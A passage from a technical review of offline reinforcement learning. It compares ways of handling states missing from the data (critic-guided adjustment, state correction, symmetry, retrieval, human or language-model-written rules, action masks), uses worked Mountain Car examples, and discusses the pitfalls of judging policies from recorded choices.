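E[ Q(s, π(s)) − β · D(π_off ‖ π) ]

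over these and the recorded states together, where π_off is the original offline policy and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from it. In this formula β sets the strength of the restraint. The method needs new states but no new rewards.

In tests on eight tasks, with eight random seeds each, the two methods beat ordinary IQL on many of the tasks, often by a wide margin. This shows that the critic contained useful information the policy had not learned, but not that the critic was right in unseen states. The starting policies were trained with the weighted-copying method that had done poorly in the same study's other comparisons, so part of the gain may come from correcting that method's weaknesses.

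Both methods rely on the critic in places where there may have been no data to correct it. If the best steering action in the example were 0.2, the same step would increase the policy's error from 0.3 to 0.48, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the mistake. The step size also matters, and someone without access to the environment would have no obvious way to choose it. For OPEX, Park and colleagues used values of β from 0.0003 in the kitchen task to 1 in two of the locomotion tasks.

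OPEX also needs continuous actions, because the critic's value has no slope between discrete actions such as "push left" and "push right". A greedy policy leaves OPEX nothing to adjust, since it already takes the action the critic values most. If the critic values every action throughout the valley at −100, its values give no reason to prefer one over another.

### Steering back to recorded states

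State correction takes a different view of the problem. Instead of working out what to do in an unseen state, the policy learns to get back to a state it knows. Mao and colleagues' method, SCAS, trains this as follows:

1. Take a recorded transition from s to s′.
2. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to s, which gives a nearby state ŝ.
3. Use a learned model M of the environment to predict where the policy's action in ŝ would lead.
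4. Penalise the policy by the squared distance between that prediction and s′.

The penalty, or regulariser, is

R = E[ exp( α(V(s′) − V(s)) ) · ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖² ]

where V is the critic's value for the policy's action in a state. Training minimises λR − (1−λ) · E[Q(s, π(s))], so λ balances returning to the data against choosing highly valued actions. The exponential factor makes the policy favour good recorded states over merely familiar ones. With α = 5, a next state worth 0.2 more than the current one gets a weight of 2.7, and one worth 0.2 less gets 0.37.

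That factor is the main change from earlier work. State deviation correction (SDC), from 2022, also perturbed recorded states and trained the policy to return, but it treated all recorded states as equally good destinations. OSR, from 2023, constrained the policy in unseen states with an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action that leads from one state to another. Unlike SCAS, both needed CQL's penalty to keep the policy away from unseen actions. In tests by Mao and colleagues, the value estimates of SDC and OSR diverged without the penalty. Mao and colleagues also prove that, in small tasks with a finite number of states, the policy that optimises the noise-free version of the regulariser takes only recorded actions.

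Using the same settings for every task, SCAS scored a total of 810.1 on twelve locomotion datasets, where 100 per dataset matches an expert. The best of eight other methods totalled 735.4. On six ant-maze datasets, SCAS totalled 410.8, against 392.4 for IQL, 289.2 for SDC and 185.2 for OSR. These benchmarks test state correction only indirectly, because they don't force a policy into unseen states. A more direct test added random noise to the policy's actions for up to 40 steps per episode, and SCAS lost less performance than CQL, TD3+BC and SDC.

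The method probably suits small deviations better than large gaps. The noise has a σ of only 0.003, while the states in most datasets are scaled to give each variable a standard deviation of 1. When Mao and colleagues raised σ to 1, performance fell sharply on all four mazes they tried. No single action can reach s′ from a badly displaced state, so the policy no longer learns anything useful from the penalty. The model M's predictions also get less reliable further from the recorded transitions it was trained on.

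One experiment in the same paper complicates this. The researchers took a maze without inner walls, deleted all transitions with a state in a rectangle covering a quarter of the map, and started the policies inside that rectangle. SCAS left it after 22.8 steps on average, compared with 37.7 for IQL and 63.8 for CQL. SCAS therefore coped with a large gap, but the gap was easy to leave because the goal lay outside it and, in an open room, the direction that leads back to the data from the edge of the gap also works from deep inside.

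The Mountain Car gap is harder. By the simulator's equations, a car at rest at −0.5 has to push left for about 30 steps to reach the recorded strip, while SCAS judges actions by where they lead after one. Even a car that got back would then have to cross the valley and climb to the flag, which is all unseen. Returning to the data can't solve a task whose goal lies in the gap. (SCAS as published is also mainly for continuous actions.)

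### Using a known symmetry

Sometimes a state missing from the data is equivalent to a recorded one. If a robot arm works the same way whichever direction its base faces, data from one direction apply to all the others. Weltevrede and colleagues studied when a learner can exploit this equivalence and how pessimism affects its ability to do so.

The test environment is a two-jointed arm whose shoulder sits on a circle and whose hand has to reach the centre. The right torques depend on the arm's pose relative to the centre, not on where the shoulder is on the circle. In the analysis, the network trains on four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and then has to control the arm from any position.

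Their first theorem concerns a very wide network that learns to reproduce a given set of pessimistic values. If these values are the same in all four orientations, and the best action's value exceeds the others by more than a certain margin, then with high probability the greedy policy is optimal in every orientation, however far the values are below the true ones. This holds because a wide network trained on symmetric data is nearly symmetric, so its values in a new orientation differ only slightly from those in a trained one. The best action still ranks first if its lead is larger than these differences.

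The printed proof that the margin doesn't depend on the amount of pessimism assumes that the pessimistic values are no larger in absolute value than the true ones. This assumption fails when pessimism is strong. For example, lowering a true value of 1 by 10 gives −9. For large amounts of pessimism, the experiments are therefore better support than the theorem.

According to their second theorem, in some tasks mild pessimism with the wrong structure does worse than severe pessimism with the right one, even though both give perfect results in training. In the proof's example, an agent stands on a circle, where one action ends the episode with a reward of 1 and the other two do nothing. With γ = 0.99, the true values are 1, 0.99 and 0.99 everywhere. The training values understate the two useless actions by η in a pattern that rotates around the circle: neither at 0 degrees, one at 90, both at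 180 and the other at 270. The useful action still ranks first in all four places. However, a network that extends this pattern to 45 degrees gives one useless action a value of about 0.99 + 0.21η. With η = 1 that value is 1.2, so the agent chooses that action forever and earns nothing.

The arm experiments fit both theorems. With symmetric values, the average return in new orientations was 0.92, 0.99 and 0.99 when pessimism lowered the values by up to 0.1, 1 and 10. With asymmetric values, it was 0.73, 0.68 and 0.23. The 0.23 overstates the failure to generalise, because that network's return was only 0.51 even in the orientations it was trained on.

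In practice the dataset determines the structure of the pessimism, and lopsided data produce lopsided values. The usual fix is data augmentation, which adds rotated copies of the recordings and trains as before. Weltevrede and colleagues instead recommend a consistency loss, an extra term that penalises the policy network for giving different outputs for a state and its rotated copy, whether or not either output is right. They trained IQL on data from a single shoulder position and averaged the results over 20 seeds:

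| Training data | No augmentation | Rotated copies added | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Suboptimal | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The advantage is largest where the data are poor. This result comes from one simple environment, though, and somebody has to know the symmetry beforehand, which is itself domain knowledge similar to a rule.

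A symmetry may help only a little, as in Mountain Car. Gravity is symmetric about the valley floor at −0.52, so a reflected recording obeys the same physics if we also reverse its velocity and action. But reflecting the far-left strip gives positions between about −0.25 and 0.15, so the data still leave out the starting positions, and the flag has no mirror image.

### Retrieving good recorded states

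*RAD* (2026) introduces a method of the same name that searches the dataset while the policy runs. It first builds a database of states from successful recordings. At run time, it finds the entries most similar to the current state, follows their recordings some way forward, and keeps the states whose return is close to the highest. Its target is whichever of these states has the most recording left after it. A network estimates how many steps away the target is, and a diffusion model fills in a path to it. The agent takes the first action on the path and repeats the process.

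This looks much further ahead than state correction. To test it on a gap in the data, the researchers deleted every recording that entered the bottom-right region of two ant mazes, then started the robot there. RAD reached the goal in 36.7% of attempts in the medium maze and in none in the large one. CQL and the three other methods in the comparison never reached it in either maze. When the researchers kept 20% of the data from the region, RAD's success rates rose to 52.2% in the medium maze and 47.8% in the large one, while the others stayed at zero.

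For comparison, RAD succeeded in 86.7% and 80.0% of attempts with complete data and the usual starting positions. So retrieval makes up for part of the missing data, and a few recordings inside the gap can make a large difference to a method that can use them. Merely looking up a recorded state at a similar position and planning towards it succeeded in 13.3% of attempts in the medium maze with no data from the region.

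If RAD finds no database entry that is similar enough, it falls back on the ordinary planner, which scored zero in these tests. The score can also depend heavily on the similarity threshold. In the kitchen task, changing the threshold from 0.9 to 0.6 lowered the score from 72.7 to 0. Retrieval also raised the time per step in the ant maze from 0.06 to 0.26 seconds, though choosing a new target only every ten steps removed most of the increase without lowering the score in the medium maze.

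People also have to decide which recordings count as successful. For the ant maze, the researchers chose those that first reached the goal after 150 to 600 steps. The researchers acknowledge that planning fails if the data contain no high-return states to aim for. The reduced Mountain Car data contain no such states.

### When rules are the better choice

Writing a rule requires somebody who knows roughly what to do in the states missing from the data. Nobody knows this for an unmapped maze, so collecting data is the only real remedy there. If somebody does know, the case for rules depends on which other remedies are available.

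| Remedy without rules | Rules are the better choice if |
|---|---|
| Collecting broader data | Nobody can return to the environment, or exploratory actions there would be dangerous |
| Adjusting actions with the critic | The critic had no data on the region, or the actions are discrete |
| Steering back to recorded states | The gap takes many steps to leave, or the goal lies inside it |
| Using a symmetry | No known symmetry links the missing states to recorded ones |
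| Retrieving recorded states | The data contain no similar state from which a good recording continues |

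## Writing rules for the missing states

People tend to explain what they know in loose sentences, such as "rock back and forth to get up the hill". A learner needs that knowledge in a form that a program can evaluate in any state. One form is a decision tree, which maps conditions on the state to an action. An earlier method called DKQ instead uses a set of weights on the types of action.

### Weights and trees

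Weights express how important each type of action is in general. In Mountain Car, somebody might give both pushes a weight of 1 and doing nothing a weight of 0.5, because coasting rarely helps. These weights are reasonable, but they are the same in every state. At the bottom of the valley, the car has to choose between left and right, which have equal weights, so the choice still depends on the critic's guess. Giving left a higher weight would help there but hurt on the final climb. Gangopadhyay and colleagues add that good weights are hard to obtain in practice, and that DKQ bases its preferences on the dataset, which doesn't include the unseen states.

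A decision tree can give different advice in different places. Each inner node i holds a condition on the state, such as "position above −0.5". Let μᵢ(s) be 1 if state s meets the condition and 0 if it does not. The node's output is then

Tᵢ(s) = μᵢ(s) · T_yes(s) + (1 − μᵢ(s)) · T_no(s)

where T_yes and T_no are the two branches below it. One of the two terms is always zero, so each state follows a single path down to a leaf, which holds an action. In Gangopadhyay and colleagues' version, a state outside the rules, or one that ends at an empty leaf, gets a random action.

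A tree that fits their description of the Mountain Car rule is:

- Position above −0.5
  - Velocity below 0.01: push left
  - Velocity 0.01 or more: push right
- Position −0.5 or below: push right

A car at rest at −0.45 meets both conditions, so the tree pushes it left. A car at −0.9 with velocity 0.02, coming back down the left slope, fails the first condition, so the tree pushes it right. Both actions are sensible. But the tree also pushes right when a car at −0.7 with velocity −0.03 is still climbing the left slope, which cuts the climb short.

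This flaw can make the rule fail. If the car starts at rest at −0.52, then by the simulator's equations the tree pushes it right for seven steps, and it crosses −0.5 at a velocity of about 0.006. That is below 0.01, so the tree pushes it left again, and the car rocks around −0.5 until time runs out. A car that starts at −0.6 crosses at about 0.015, which is fast enough to avoid this. In Gangopadhyay and colleagues' tests, the rule's own scores had a spread of 52, which would fit a rule that works from some starting positions and fails from others.

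Their second kind of tree is for grid worlds, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting moving balls or stepping into lava. The state is a list of 98 numbers. Entry 52 describes the cell in front of the agent, entry 40 the cell to its right and entry 68 the cell to its left. A value of 0.2 means a wall, 0.6 a ball and 0.9 lava. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. One simple way to write an avoidance rule with these entries is:

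- Front clear: move forward
- Front blocked
  - Right clear: turn right
  - Right blocked
    - Left clear: turn left
    - Left blocked: no recommendation

This tree turns the agent left when there is a ball in front (0.6), a wall on the right (0.2) and nothing on the left. It moves the agent forward when the cell in front is clear and there is lava on the right (0.9). Neither state could occur in the training data, because Gangopadhyay and colleagues had removed every state with an obstacle on the right. The tree works in these states because it does not use the other 95 numbers. It also does not take the goal into account, so the learner has to learn how to reach the goal from the recordings.

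### Coverage and overlap

The rules have to cover the missing states, or at least those the policy is likely to enter. For Mountain Car, that means covering the starting positions first.

The rules also have to cover some of the recorded states. Gangopadhyay and colleagues compare the rules' actions with the critic's only in recorded states that the rules cover. Without that overlap, the data could not correct a bad rule, and in their method the rules could not influence the critic either.

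It is useful to check the overlap leaf by leaf. In the tree above, every state left in the reduced Mountain Car data ends at the last leaf, "push right". The expert's recordings can correct that leaf, but none of them reaches the leaf that pushes left, so the advice for half of the starting positions depends entirely on whoever wrote the rule.

Gangopadhyay and colleagues removed different parts of the Mountain Car expert data and trained their method on the rest, which gives some idea of how much the overlap matters. The method scored −147.8 without the states whose velocity was below 0.01 and −128.5 without those above it, so the lower-velocity states seem to matter more. The evidence on position is unclear. They call the states above −0.5 the most informative, but the score was worse without the states below −0.5 (−151.0) than without those above it (−121.9).

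The rules may be partial, since the learner can fall back on its data elsewhere. They may also be far from optimal. Gangopadhyay and colleagues' argument requires only that

Q*(s, a_rule) > Q*(s, a_policy)

where Q* is the true value under the best policy, a_rule is the action that the rules lead to, and a_policy is the one that ordinary offline learning would choose. If the alternative is a car that stalls forever, almost any rocking motion passes. However, they state the condition for recorded states that the rules cover, while the benefit has to come in the missing ones. Nobody can verify it there without knowing Q*.

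### Good agents avoid the states where advice matters

An expert's recordings often contain the least data about the situations that call for advice. Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models*, when they trained decision trees to copy successful agents. One task was to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. A good agent does this quickly, so most of its recordings show a pendulum that is already balanced. Other states never appear because the agent has learned to avoid them. A tree trained on these near-perfect episodes chose wrong actions as soon as it left the states those episodes covered.

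More recordings of the same expert would not help much. In *Guiding Offline Reinforcement Learning Using a Safety Expert*, Verma, Kalwar and colleagues therefore add a safety expert as a second source of knowledge, to discourage unsafe actions in states that the dataset barely represents. An interviewer should likewise spend most of the time with a specialist on what to do after something has gone wrong, since the recordings already cover the normal course of the job.

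### People as a source of rules

The most direct evidence that ordinary people can write usable trees comes from Silva and Gombolay (2019), in *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning*. They asked 15 people, mostly computer science students, to steer two drones tracking two simulated wildfires. Each participant saw the task, talked through a strategy, and assembled a tree on screen from ready-made conditions ("Fire 1 is to my west") and actions. The session took about 45 minutes.

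The score was the negative distance between drones and fires. Before training, the participants' trees had a median score of −23, against −87 for the same kind of network with random settings. After practice in the simulator, the medians were −7.9 and −52. Experience with robots or strategy games made no difference. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had already picked the relevant conditions, which is a large part of the work. The later scores also depend on practice that an offline learner doesn't get.

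Silva and Gombolay also show how a spoken rule becomes something a network can adjust. Their example is cart-pole, where a cart has to move left or right to balance a pole. A person says: if the cart is right of centre, move left, otherwise move right. The state has four numbers, with the cart's position first. The rule becomes a node with weights w = (1, 0, 0, 0) and threshold c = 0, whose output is

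D = σ( α(w · s − c) )

The sigmoid function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and α sets how sharp the decision is. For the state (2, 1, 0, 3) with α = 1, D = σ(2) = 0.88, so moving left gets a weight of 0.88 and moving right 0.12. If the position were 0.1 instead of 2, the weights would be 0.52 and 0.48. Training by gradient descent can then shift the threshold or bring in the other three numbers, which it could not do with a strict yes-or-no condition.

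### Controllers and earlier agents

Many tasks already have a handwritten controller. Gymnasium, the software library that supplies several of these test tasks, includes one for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land softly on a pad. This controller succeeds in about 89% of attempts. A handwritten controller can compute an action in any state, including those missing from the data, though its author may never have tested it in those states.

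A trained agent can also supply rules if somebody turns its behaviour into a tree. Engelhardt and colleagues did this for seven tasks, and their Mountain Car tree has a single node:

0.3072 × position − 34.55 × velocity ≤ −0.1461

If the condition holds, the car pushes right, and otherwise it pushes left. Because the velocity term dominates, the car in effect pushes in the direction it is already moving. For the car at −0.7 with velocity −0.03, the left side of the condition is 0.82, so the car pushes left and keeps climbing. The tree averaged −107.5 over 100 episodes with five adjustable numbers, compared with 134,656 in the agent behind it. It performs much better than the hand-written tree and is almost as short, although few people would come up with the way its condition mixes position and velocity.

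The way Engelhardt and colleagues collected examples affected how deep the trees had to be. Trees trained only on the agent's own episodes needed a depth of 3 to solve Mountain Car and 9 for the pendulum. They then ran each imperfect tree, recorded the action the agent would have taken in the states the tree reached, and trained again on the enlarged set. This cut the depths to 1 and 5. The method needs a working agent and an environment to run the trees in, which someone with only a fixed dataset lacks.

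An agent's advice is also unreliable in states it has never visited. In Mountain Car, Engelhardt and colleagues found parts of the state space that the agent never reached in its episodes and where its actions were wrong. When they sampled states at random across the whole state space, the trees learned these mistakes too. So an earlier agent is a good source of rules only if its experience included the missing states.

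Koirala and Fleming (2025), in *Solving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Decision Tree Regression*, fit a tree to the offline dataset to get a policy that trains within minutes. The result may be readable, but the tree contains no knowledge from outside the data, so it does not solve the problem of missing states.

### Language models as a source of rules

A specialist may be able to describe a strategy but not program it. In *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to turn a plain English description into a small policy network. Every intermediate quantity in the network has a meaning, such as the angle at which a spacecraft should fly. GPT-4o listed these quantities, ordered them by dependence, marked each link as positive or negative, and set rough starting weights. The researchers then tuned the weights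 by behaviour cloning on a few demonstrations.

On Lunar Lander, the demonstrations came from the Gymnasium controller, and the description was a researcher's account of that controller's strategy. The structured policy had 15 parameters. With the same number of demonstrations, its success rate was at least 20% higher than an ordinary network of similar size achieved, and at least 7% higher than a network 25 times larger achieved.

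In the second task, a car race, a researcher supplied both the driving and the description. One instruction was to steer less as speed rises, and the model turned it into a factor of (1 − speed) in the steering formula. Ordinary networks trained on two demonstrations sometimes spun off the track, and no demonstration showed how to recover. The structured policy drove well with only two. When Zhu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to its actions, which range from −1 to 1, it kept about 65% of its reward, while the ordinary network lost far more.

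The noise test comes closest to the problem of unseen states, because noise pushes the car into positions that the demonstrations lack. But nobody deleted a region of the data, and there were only two tasks. Success also depended on the starting weights, falling from 89% to 70% on Lunar Lander when they were random. Code that a person wrote from the same description did about as well as the model's (88%), so the benefit of using the model is that it saves labour.

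Duong, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM*, let a language model act instead of using rules. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 played ten episodes of each of six simple tasks. An ordinary learner trained on those recordings for 1,000 steps and then practised in the environment. Its reward, averaged over five random seeds, was up to four times that of a learner that started from nothing. Recordings of random actions were much less useful. Larger models had no clear advantage, and in one cart-pole comparison the learner did worse with the recordings than without them.

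The model's own play was often poor, and practice then corrected it. An offline learner cannot practice and would keep the poor actions, so this result supports using language models to draft rules more than to write finished ones. Both studies used 2024 models, and current ones may well write better rules.

### Checking the rules before training

Small mistakes in rules can greatly reduce a policy's reward. Silva and Gombolay randomly reversed parts of their rules at a rate of 5% and then trained as usual. The average reward fell by about 5% in cart-pole but by 43% in a task from the strategy game StarCraft II. Four checks can catch many such mistakes early.

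To measure how well rules cover the missing states, one can draw states at random from the gap and count how many get a recommendation. The Mountain Car tree scores 100%, but so does any tree with an action in every leaf, even if some leaves hold only an "otherwise" default. Leaving out those defaults gives a more informative count. The tree's only considered advice, to push left when slow, applies to about 45% of the missing region by area. Random draws also include impossible states, so the starting positions should be counted separately.

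Rules written separately by several people can contradict each other, whereas a single decision tree cannot contradict itself because each state reaches only one leaf. For example, "push left when slow near the bottom" and "push right when right of the valley floor" call for opposite actions when a car is at rest at position −0.45. Running all the rules over a grid of states finds such conflicts, and someone then has to decide which rule takes priority.

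**Agreement with the expert.** Over the n recorded states that the rules cover, compute

A = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[ rule(sᵢ) = aᵢ ]

where aᵢ is the expert's action and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the Mountain Car strip held 1,000 recordings, and in 400 of them the expert was climbing and pushing left. The tree pushes right throughout, so A is 60%. The pattern of the mismatches is more useful than the total. All 400 have a negative velocity, which suggests splitting that leaf, so that the car pushes left while it is still moving left. That would also free the car that got stuck around −0.5.

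Measuring the return of the rules alone, without a learner, exposes errors that look harmless on paper. When Engelhardt and colleagues ran a Mountain Car policy that another group had published, it scored −200, the worst possible result. They concluded that the printed version had its actions the wrong way round. With the actions swapped, it scored −163, still far from the published −108.

A modest score is no reason to throw the rules away. Gangopadhyay and colleagues' rules all did worse alone than CQL did with complete data:

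| Task | Rules alone | CQL with complete data |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | −159.9 | −128.6 |
| Cart-pole | 57.0 | 364.1 |
| Lunar Lander | 52.5 | 167.7 |
| Grid with moving balls | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Grid with lava | 0.27 | 0.53 |

This last check needs a simulator or a safe place to experiment. A hospital has neither for many treatments, but it can show a second specialist a sample of the missing states and compare the specialist's choices with the rules.

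## Restricting value updates to actions the rules favour

Rules can restrict the maximum in the Bellman target to certain next actions. *Domain Knowledge Guided Offline Q Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and Yu, 2021) does this in DKQ, the method that puts weights on types of action.

### Groups of actions and their weights

DKQ expresses knowledge as a list of pairs (fᵢ, αᵢ). Each fᵢ marks out a group of actions, with fᵢ(a) = 1 for actions in the group and 0 for all others. The number αᵢ is the group's weight. No weight is negative, and together they sum to one. Groups may overlap, and an expert who disapproves of a group can give it a weight of zero. The target then becomes

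y = r + γ · Σᵢ αᵢ · max over a′ in group i of Q(s′,a′)

The ordinary update takes one maximum over all actions. DKQ takes the maximum within each group, then a weighted average of the results. The two updates are identical when there is only one group and it contains every action.

In the earlier Mountain Car transition that ends just beyond the data, the ordinary target was −5.95 instead of −20.8. Suppose the critic's estimates there were −5 for doing nothing, −20 for pushing left and −22 for pushing right, and an expert puts the two pushes in a group with weight 0.8 and doing nothing in a group with weight 0.2. The weighted average of the highest estimate in each group is 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−5) = −17, so the target becomes −17.83 and the error falls from almost 15 to about 3.

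That worked because the overrated action was in the low-weight group. If the critic had estimated −5 for pushing left and −20 for doing nothing, the target would be −8.92, still almost 12 too high.

### Convergence and the cost of the weights

Zhang and colleagues prove that repeated updates bring all critics towards the same values, wherever they start. Suppose two critics differ by at most d on any action in any state. Their highest values within a group then also differ by at most d, and so do the weighted averages, because the weights sum to one. Discounting multiplies this bound by γ, so after one round the critics differ by at most γd. With γ = 0.9, a difference of 10 shrinks to less than 0.1 in 44 rounds.

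The solution never exceeds the ordinary optimal value, because the best action in a group can't be worth more than the best action overall. If DKQ and ordinary Q-learning start from the same table, DKQ's values are no higher after any round, and therefore no higher in the limit.

These lower values are the true values of a policy that, at each step, draws a group with probability equal to the group's weight and takes the best action in that group. A weight of 0.2 on doing nothing therefore means assuming that the car will coast on a fifth of its steps. DKQ's pessimism comes from this assumption, not from a check on which actions the data contain.

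The weights can cost at most

|Q_F(s,a) − Q*(s,a)| ≤ γ/(1−γ) · Σᵢ αᵢ · max over s of Δᵢ(s)

where Q_F is DKQ's solution and Δᵢ(s) is the value of the best action in state s minus the value of the best action in group i. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The first group contains the best action in every state, so its gap is 0. The second group's best action is up to 2 worse, so its gap is 2. The weighted sum is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and γ/(1−γ) is 9, so the loss is at most 3.6. The 0.4 is the most that drawing a group at random can cost on an average step, and the 9 adds up the discounted steps that follow the first action.

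The limit is sensitive to both the weights and γ. Swapping the weights raises it to 14.4, and increasing γ to 0.99 with the original weights raises it to 39.6. Computing the gaps also requires either the optimal values or DKQ's exact solution, neither of which is available in a real task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DKQ relies on the expert's knowledge regardless of its quality.

All of this assumes that the learner updates every action in every state, which a fixed dataset doesn't allow. For a critic fitted by regression, Zhang and colleagues prove only that errors build up no further than in ordinary updates. If each round adds an error of at most δ, the total error is at most δ/(1−γ). This bound gives no protection in unseen states.

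### Suggesting whom to research in a family tree

The main test of DKQ used Ancestry's own data. A family tree on the site can contain hundreds of people, and amateur users often don't know whom to research next, so the policy suggested a relative. The data covered 95,363 steps from a month of activity on 1,000 trees. Saving a historical record earned 10 points, and looking at a relative without saving anything earned 1.

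Zhang and colleagues' first group contained the ten relatives the user had worked on most recently, and their second contained relatives within two steps of kinship of those ten. Both groups reflected an earlier finding that users tend to continue near where they left off. Other groups, such as everyone within three generations of the tree's central person, served as comparisons. When a policy combined groups, it weighted them equally.

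The researchers had not tried the policies on users, so they compared each policy's suggestion with the relative the user actually chose:

| Policy | Mean reward where it agreed with the user | Mean reward where it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ten recent relatives | 13.92 | 7.21 |
| Relatives near the recent ones | 13.27 | 6.82 |
| Both of these groups | 14.04 | 7.26 |
| Within three generations | 16.74 | 8.19 |
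| Learning without rules | 15.91 | 7.85 |
| Always the last relative worked on | 8.41 | 8.13 |

A good policy should agree with users on steps that earned high rewards and disagree on steps that earned low ones. By this measure, the two groups of rules based on real knowledge did not improve the policy. The ratio of reward on steps where the policy agreed with users to reward on steps where it disagreed was 2.03 without rules and between 1.93 and 1.95 with them.

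The rules did increase agreement. Without them, the policy chose the same relative as the user on only about 5% of steps. For the first three policies in the table, agreement can be worked out from the rewards as roughly 15% to 22%, because the two means, weighted by how often each case occurs, must give the same overall average for every policy on the same data. Zhang and colleagues take higher agreement as a sign that a policy depends less on guesses about unseen actions. That is plausible, but the groups describe what users already tended to do, so favouring them almost guarantees higher agreement.

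### What recorded choices cannot show

None of these figures measures how many records users would find if they followed the suggestions. When 5% of the policy's choices match those in the data, the data contain no outcomes for the other 95%.

The steps where the policy agrees with the user may also be unusual. Suppose every step earns 12 points in half the trees and 4 in the other half, whichever relative the user picks. A policy that repeats the user's choice in the first half and differs from it in the second would score 12 on the steps with agreement and 4 on the rest. Its ratio of 3 would be higher than that of any policy in the table, even though following it would not change the points earned.

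The measure also covers only one step at a time, but a policy that people follow changes the tree and their later choices. Evaluating a sequence of suggestions directly requires users who happened to make the same choices at every step. If agreement were 5% at each step and independent between steps, five matches in a row would occur about three times in ten million.

Zhang and colleagues credit *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) with inspiring their measure, but that paper warns that ad hoc measures of this sort can mislead. In its example, policies learned from sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the policies favoured minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried. *Challenges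 for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) discusses a popular chart in which mortality is lowest where the doctor's dose matches the policy's. A policy that picks doses at random or never treats anyone can produce a similar curve.

More careful estimates can also be wrong. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained CQL on the records of 44,894 Korean stroke patients and used a separately trained critic to evaluate the resulting policy. The policy appeared to beat the physicians (p = 0.0002). When Rhee subtracted the part of the reward that each patient's initial condition predicted, the apparent gain fell by three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Across about 450 training runs, estimates from the learners' own action values were 5 to 131 times larger than the separate critic's.

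A live trial is the only way to see how people respond to a policy. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) makes this point about clinicians, who may adapt to a system's advice or tire of its alerts. Ancestry's users might similarly ignore the relatives it suggests.

### The Acrobot comparison

Zhang and colleagues also tested DKQ on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum. The learner applies one of three torques at the joint between the links and must swing the tip above a set height. The dataset had 30 episodes averaging 325 transitions each. The researchers compared DKQ with BCQ, Fujimoto and colleagues' method, which trains an extra network to propose actions like the recorded ones. Over 30 repetitions, the median training time was 77 seconds for DKQ and 353 seconds for BCQ, and their estimated performance was similar.

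This comparison doesn't test whether knowledge helps, because each update took the maximum over two torques drawn at random from the three. The highest-valued torque is in two of the three possible pairs, so if its value were overestimated, it would still set the target two times in three. The result shows that a learner saves time by not training a second network. The performance figures were again estimated from recorded data, although the policy could have been run in Acrobot, which is a simulator.

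### Letting the permitted actions depend on the state

DKQ's groups are formally the same in every state. This mattered less in the family trees because one feature of a relative, "recently worked on", changes as the user moves around the tree. Mountain Car's actions have no such feature, so the weights can't guide the choice between left and right.

Every DKQ update also starts from a recorded transition, so the critic is never directly trained on what to do in states the data do not cover. The method discourages unseen actions and can lower the value of a recorded action that leads to one of those states.

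Some recent work still allows the same set of actions in every state. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) cut the possible combinations of six ventilator settings from 26,880 to the 1,870 that appear in their hospital data. They reason that clinicians avoid dangerous combinations, so removing the unrecorded ones makes the policy safer. But a combination that clinicians used for one kind of patient remains available for all the others.

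Other methods vary the set by state. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the general target as

y = r + γ · max over a′ in C(s′) of Q(s′,a′)

where C(s′) is the set of permitted actions in the next state. Their own set contains actions close to a recorded one, with more leeway around recorded actions that turned out badly. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, permit any action whose estimated probability in the recorded behaviour exceeds a threshold, and they argue against favouring the common actions within that set. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) similarly excludes treatments that clinicians would rarely choose for a patient in that state. All three sets come from the data,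 so like other policy constraints they are unreliable in unseen states.

A human-written rule can define the set of allowed actions without data. Researchers call this an action mask, a function m(s,a) that equals 1 if the rule permits action a in state s and 0 otherwise. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (Stappert, Lutz et al., 2025) tested such masks on three industrial problems. In one, a company must keep its electricity load below a limit and may switch off the air conditioning only three times a day. The mask forbade switching it off unless the forecast load was high. Without a mask, the trained policy failed in all 100 test runs at every level of forecast error. With the strictest mask, it succeeded in all 100 when forecasts were perfect and in 34 when they were least accurate.

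Stappert and colleagues' inventory problem shows that masking with a merely decent rule can raise costs. They used a standard formula for reordering stock and permitted only orders near the amount it gave, or only orders at least that large. Both masks reduced costs when running out of stock was expensive. When running out was cheap, the formula gave poor order quantities and both masks raised costs, by 9% and 16% with unpredictable delivery times. If the rule is wrong, the mask forbids the better action, so training can't correct the mistake. The policies were trained in simulators, where they could practise, so these results don't carry over directly to fixed data.

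The closest example with fixed data comes from football. In *Expandable Decision-Making States for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in Soccer Tactical Analysis*, Ide, Someya and colleagues (2025) learned action values from recorded Japanese league matches. Their mask set the value of every forbidden action to −9999, so only the player with the ball could pass or shoot. With their richer description of the game, the error in predicting players' actions fell from 2.43 to 2.11.

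Much of that drop may come simply from ruling out impossible actions, which lowers the error even for a model that has learned nothing. Guessing evenly among all 16 actions would give an error of ln 16 = 2.77, while guessing evenly among the nine open to a player without the ball would give ln 9 = 2.20. The update also uses the action the player took next, so it has no maximum over actions for the mask to restrict. Nobody has played a match with the policy.

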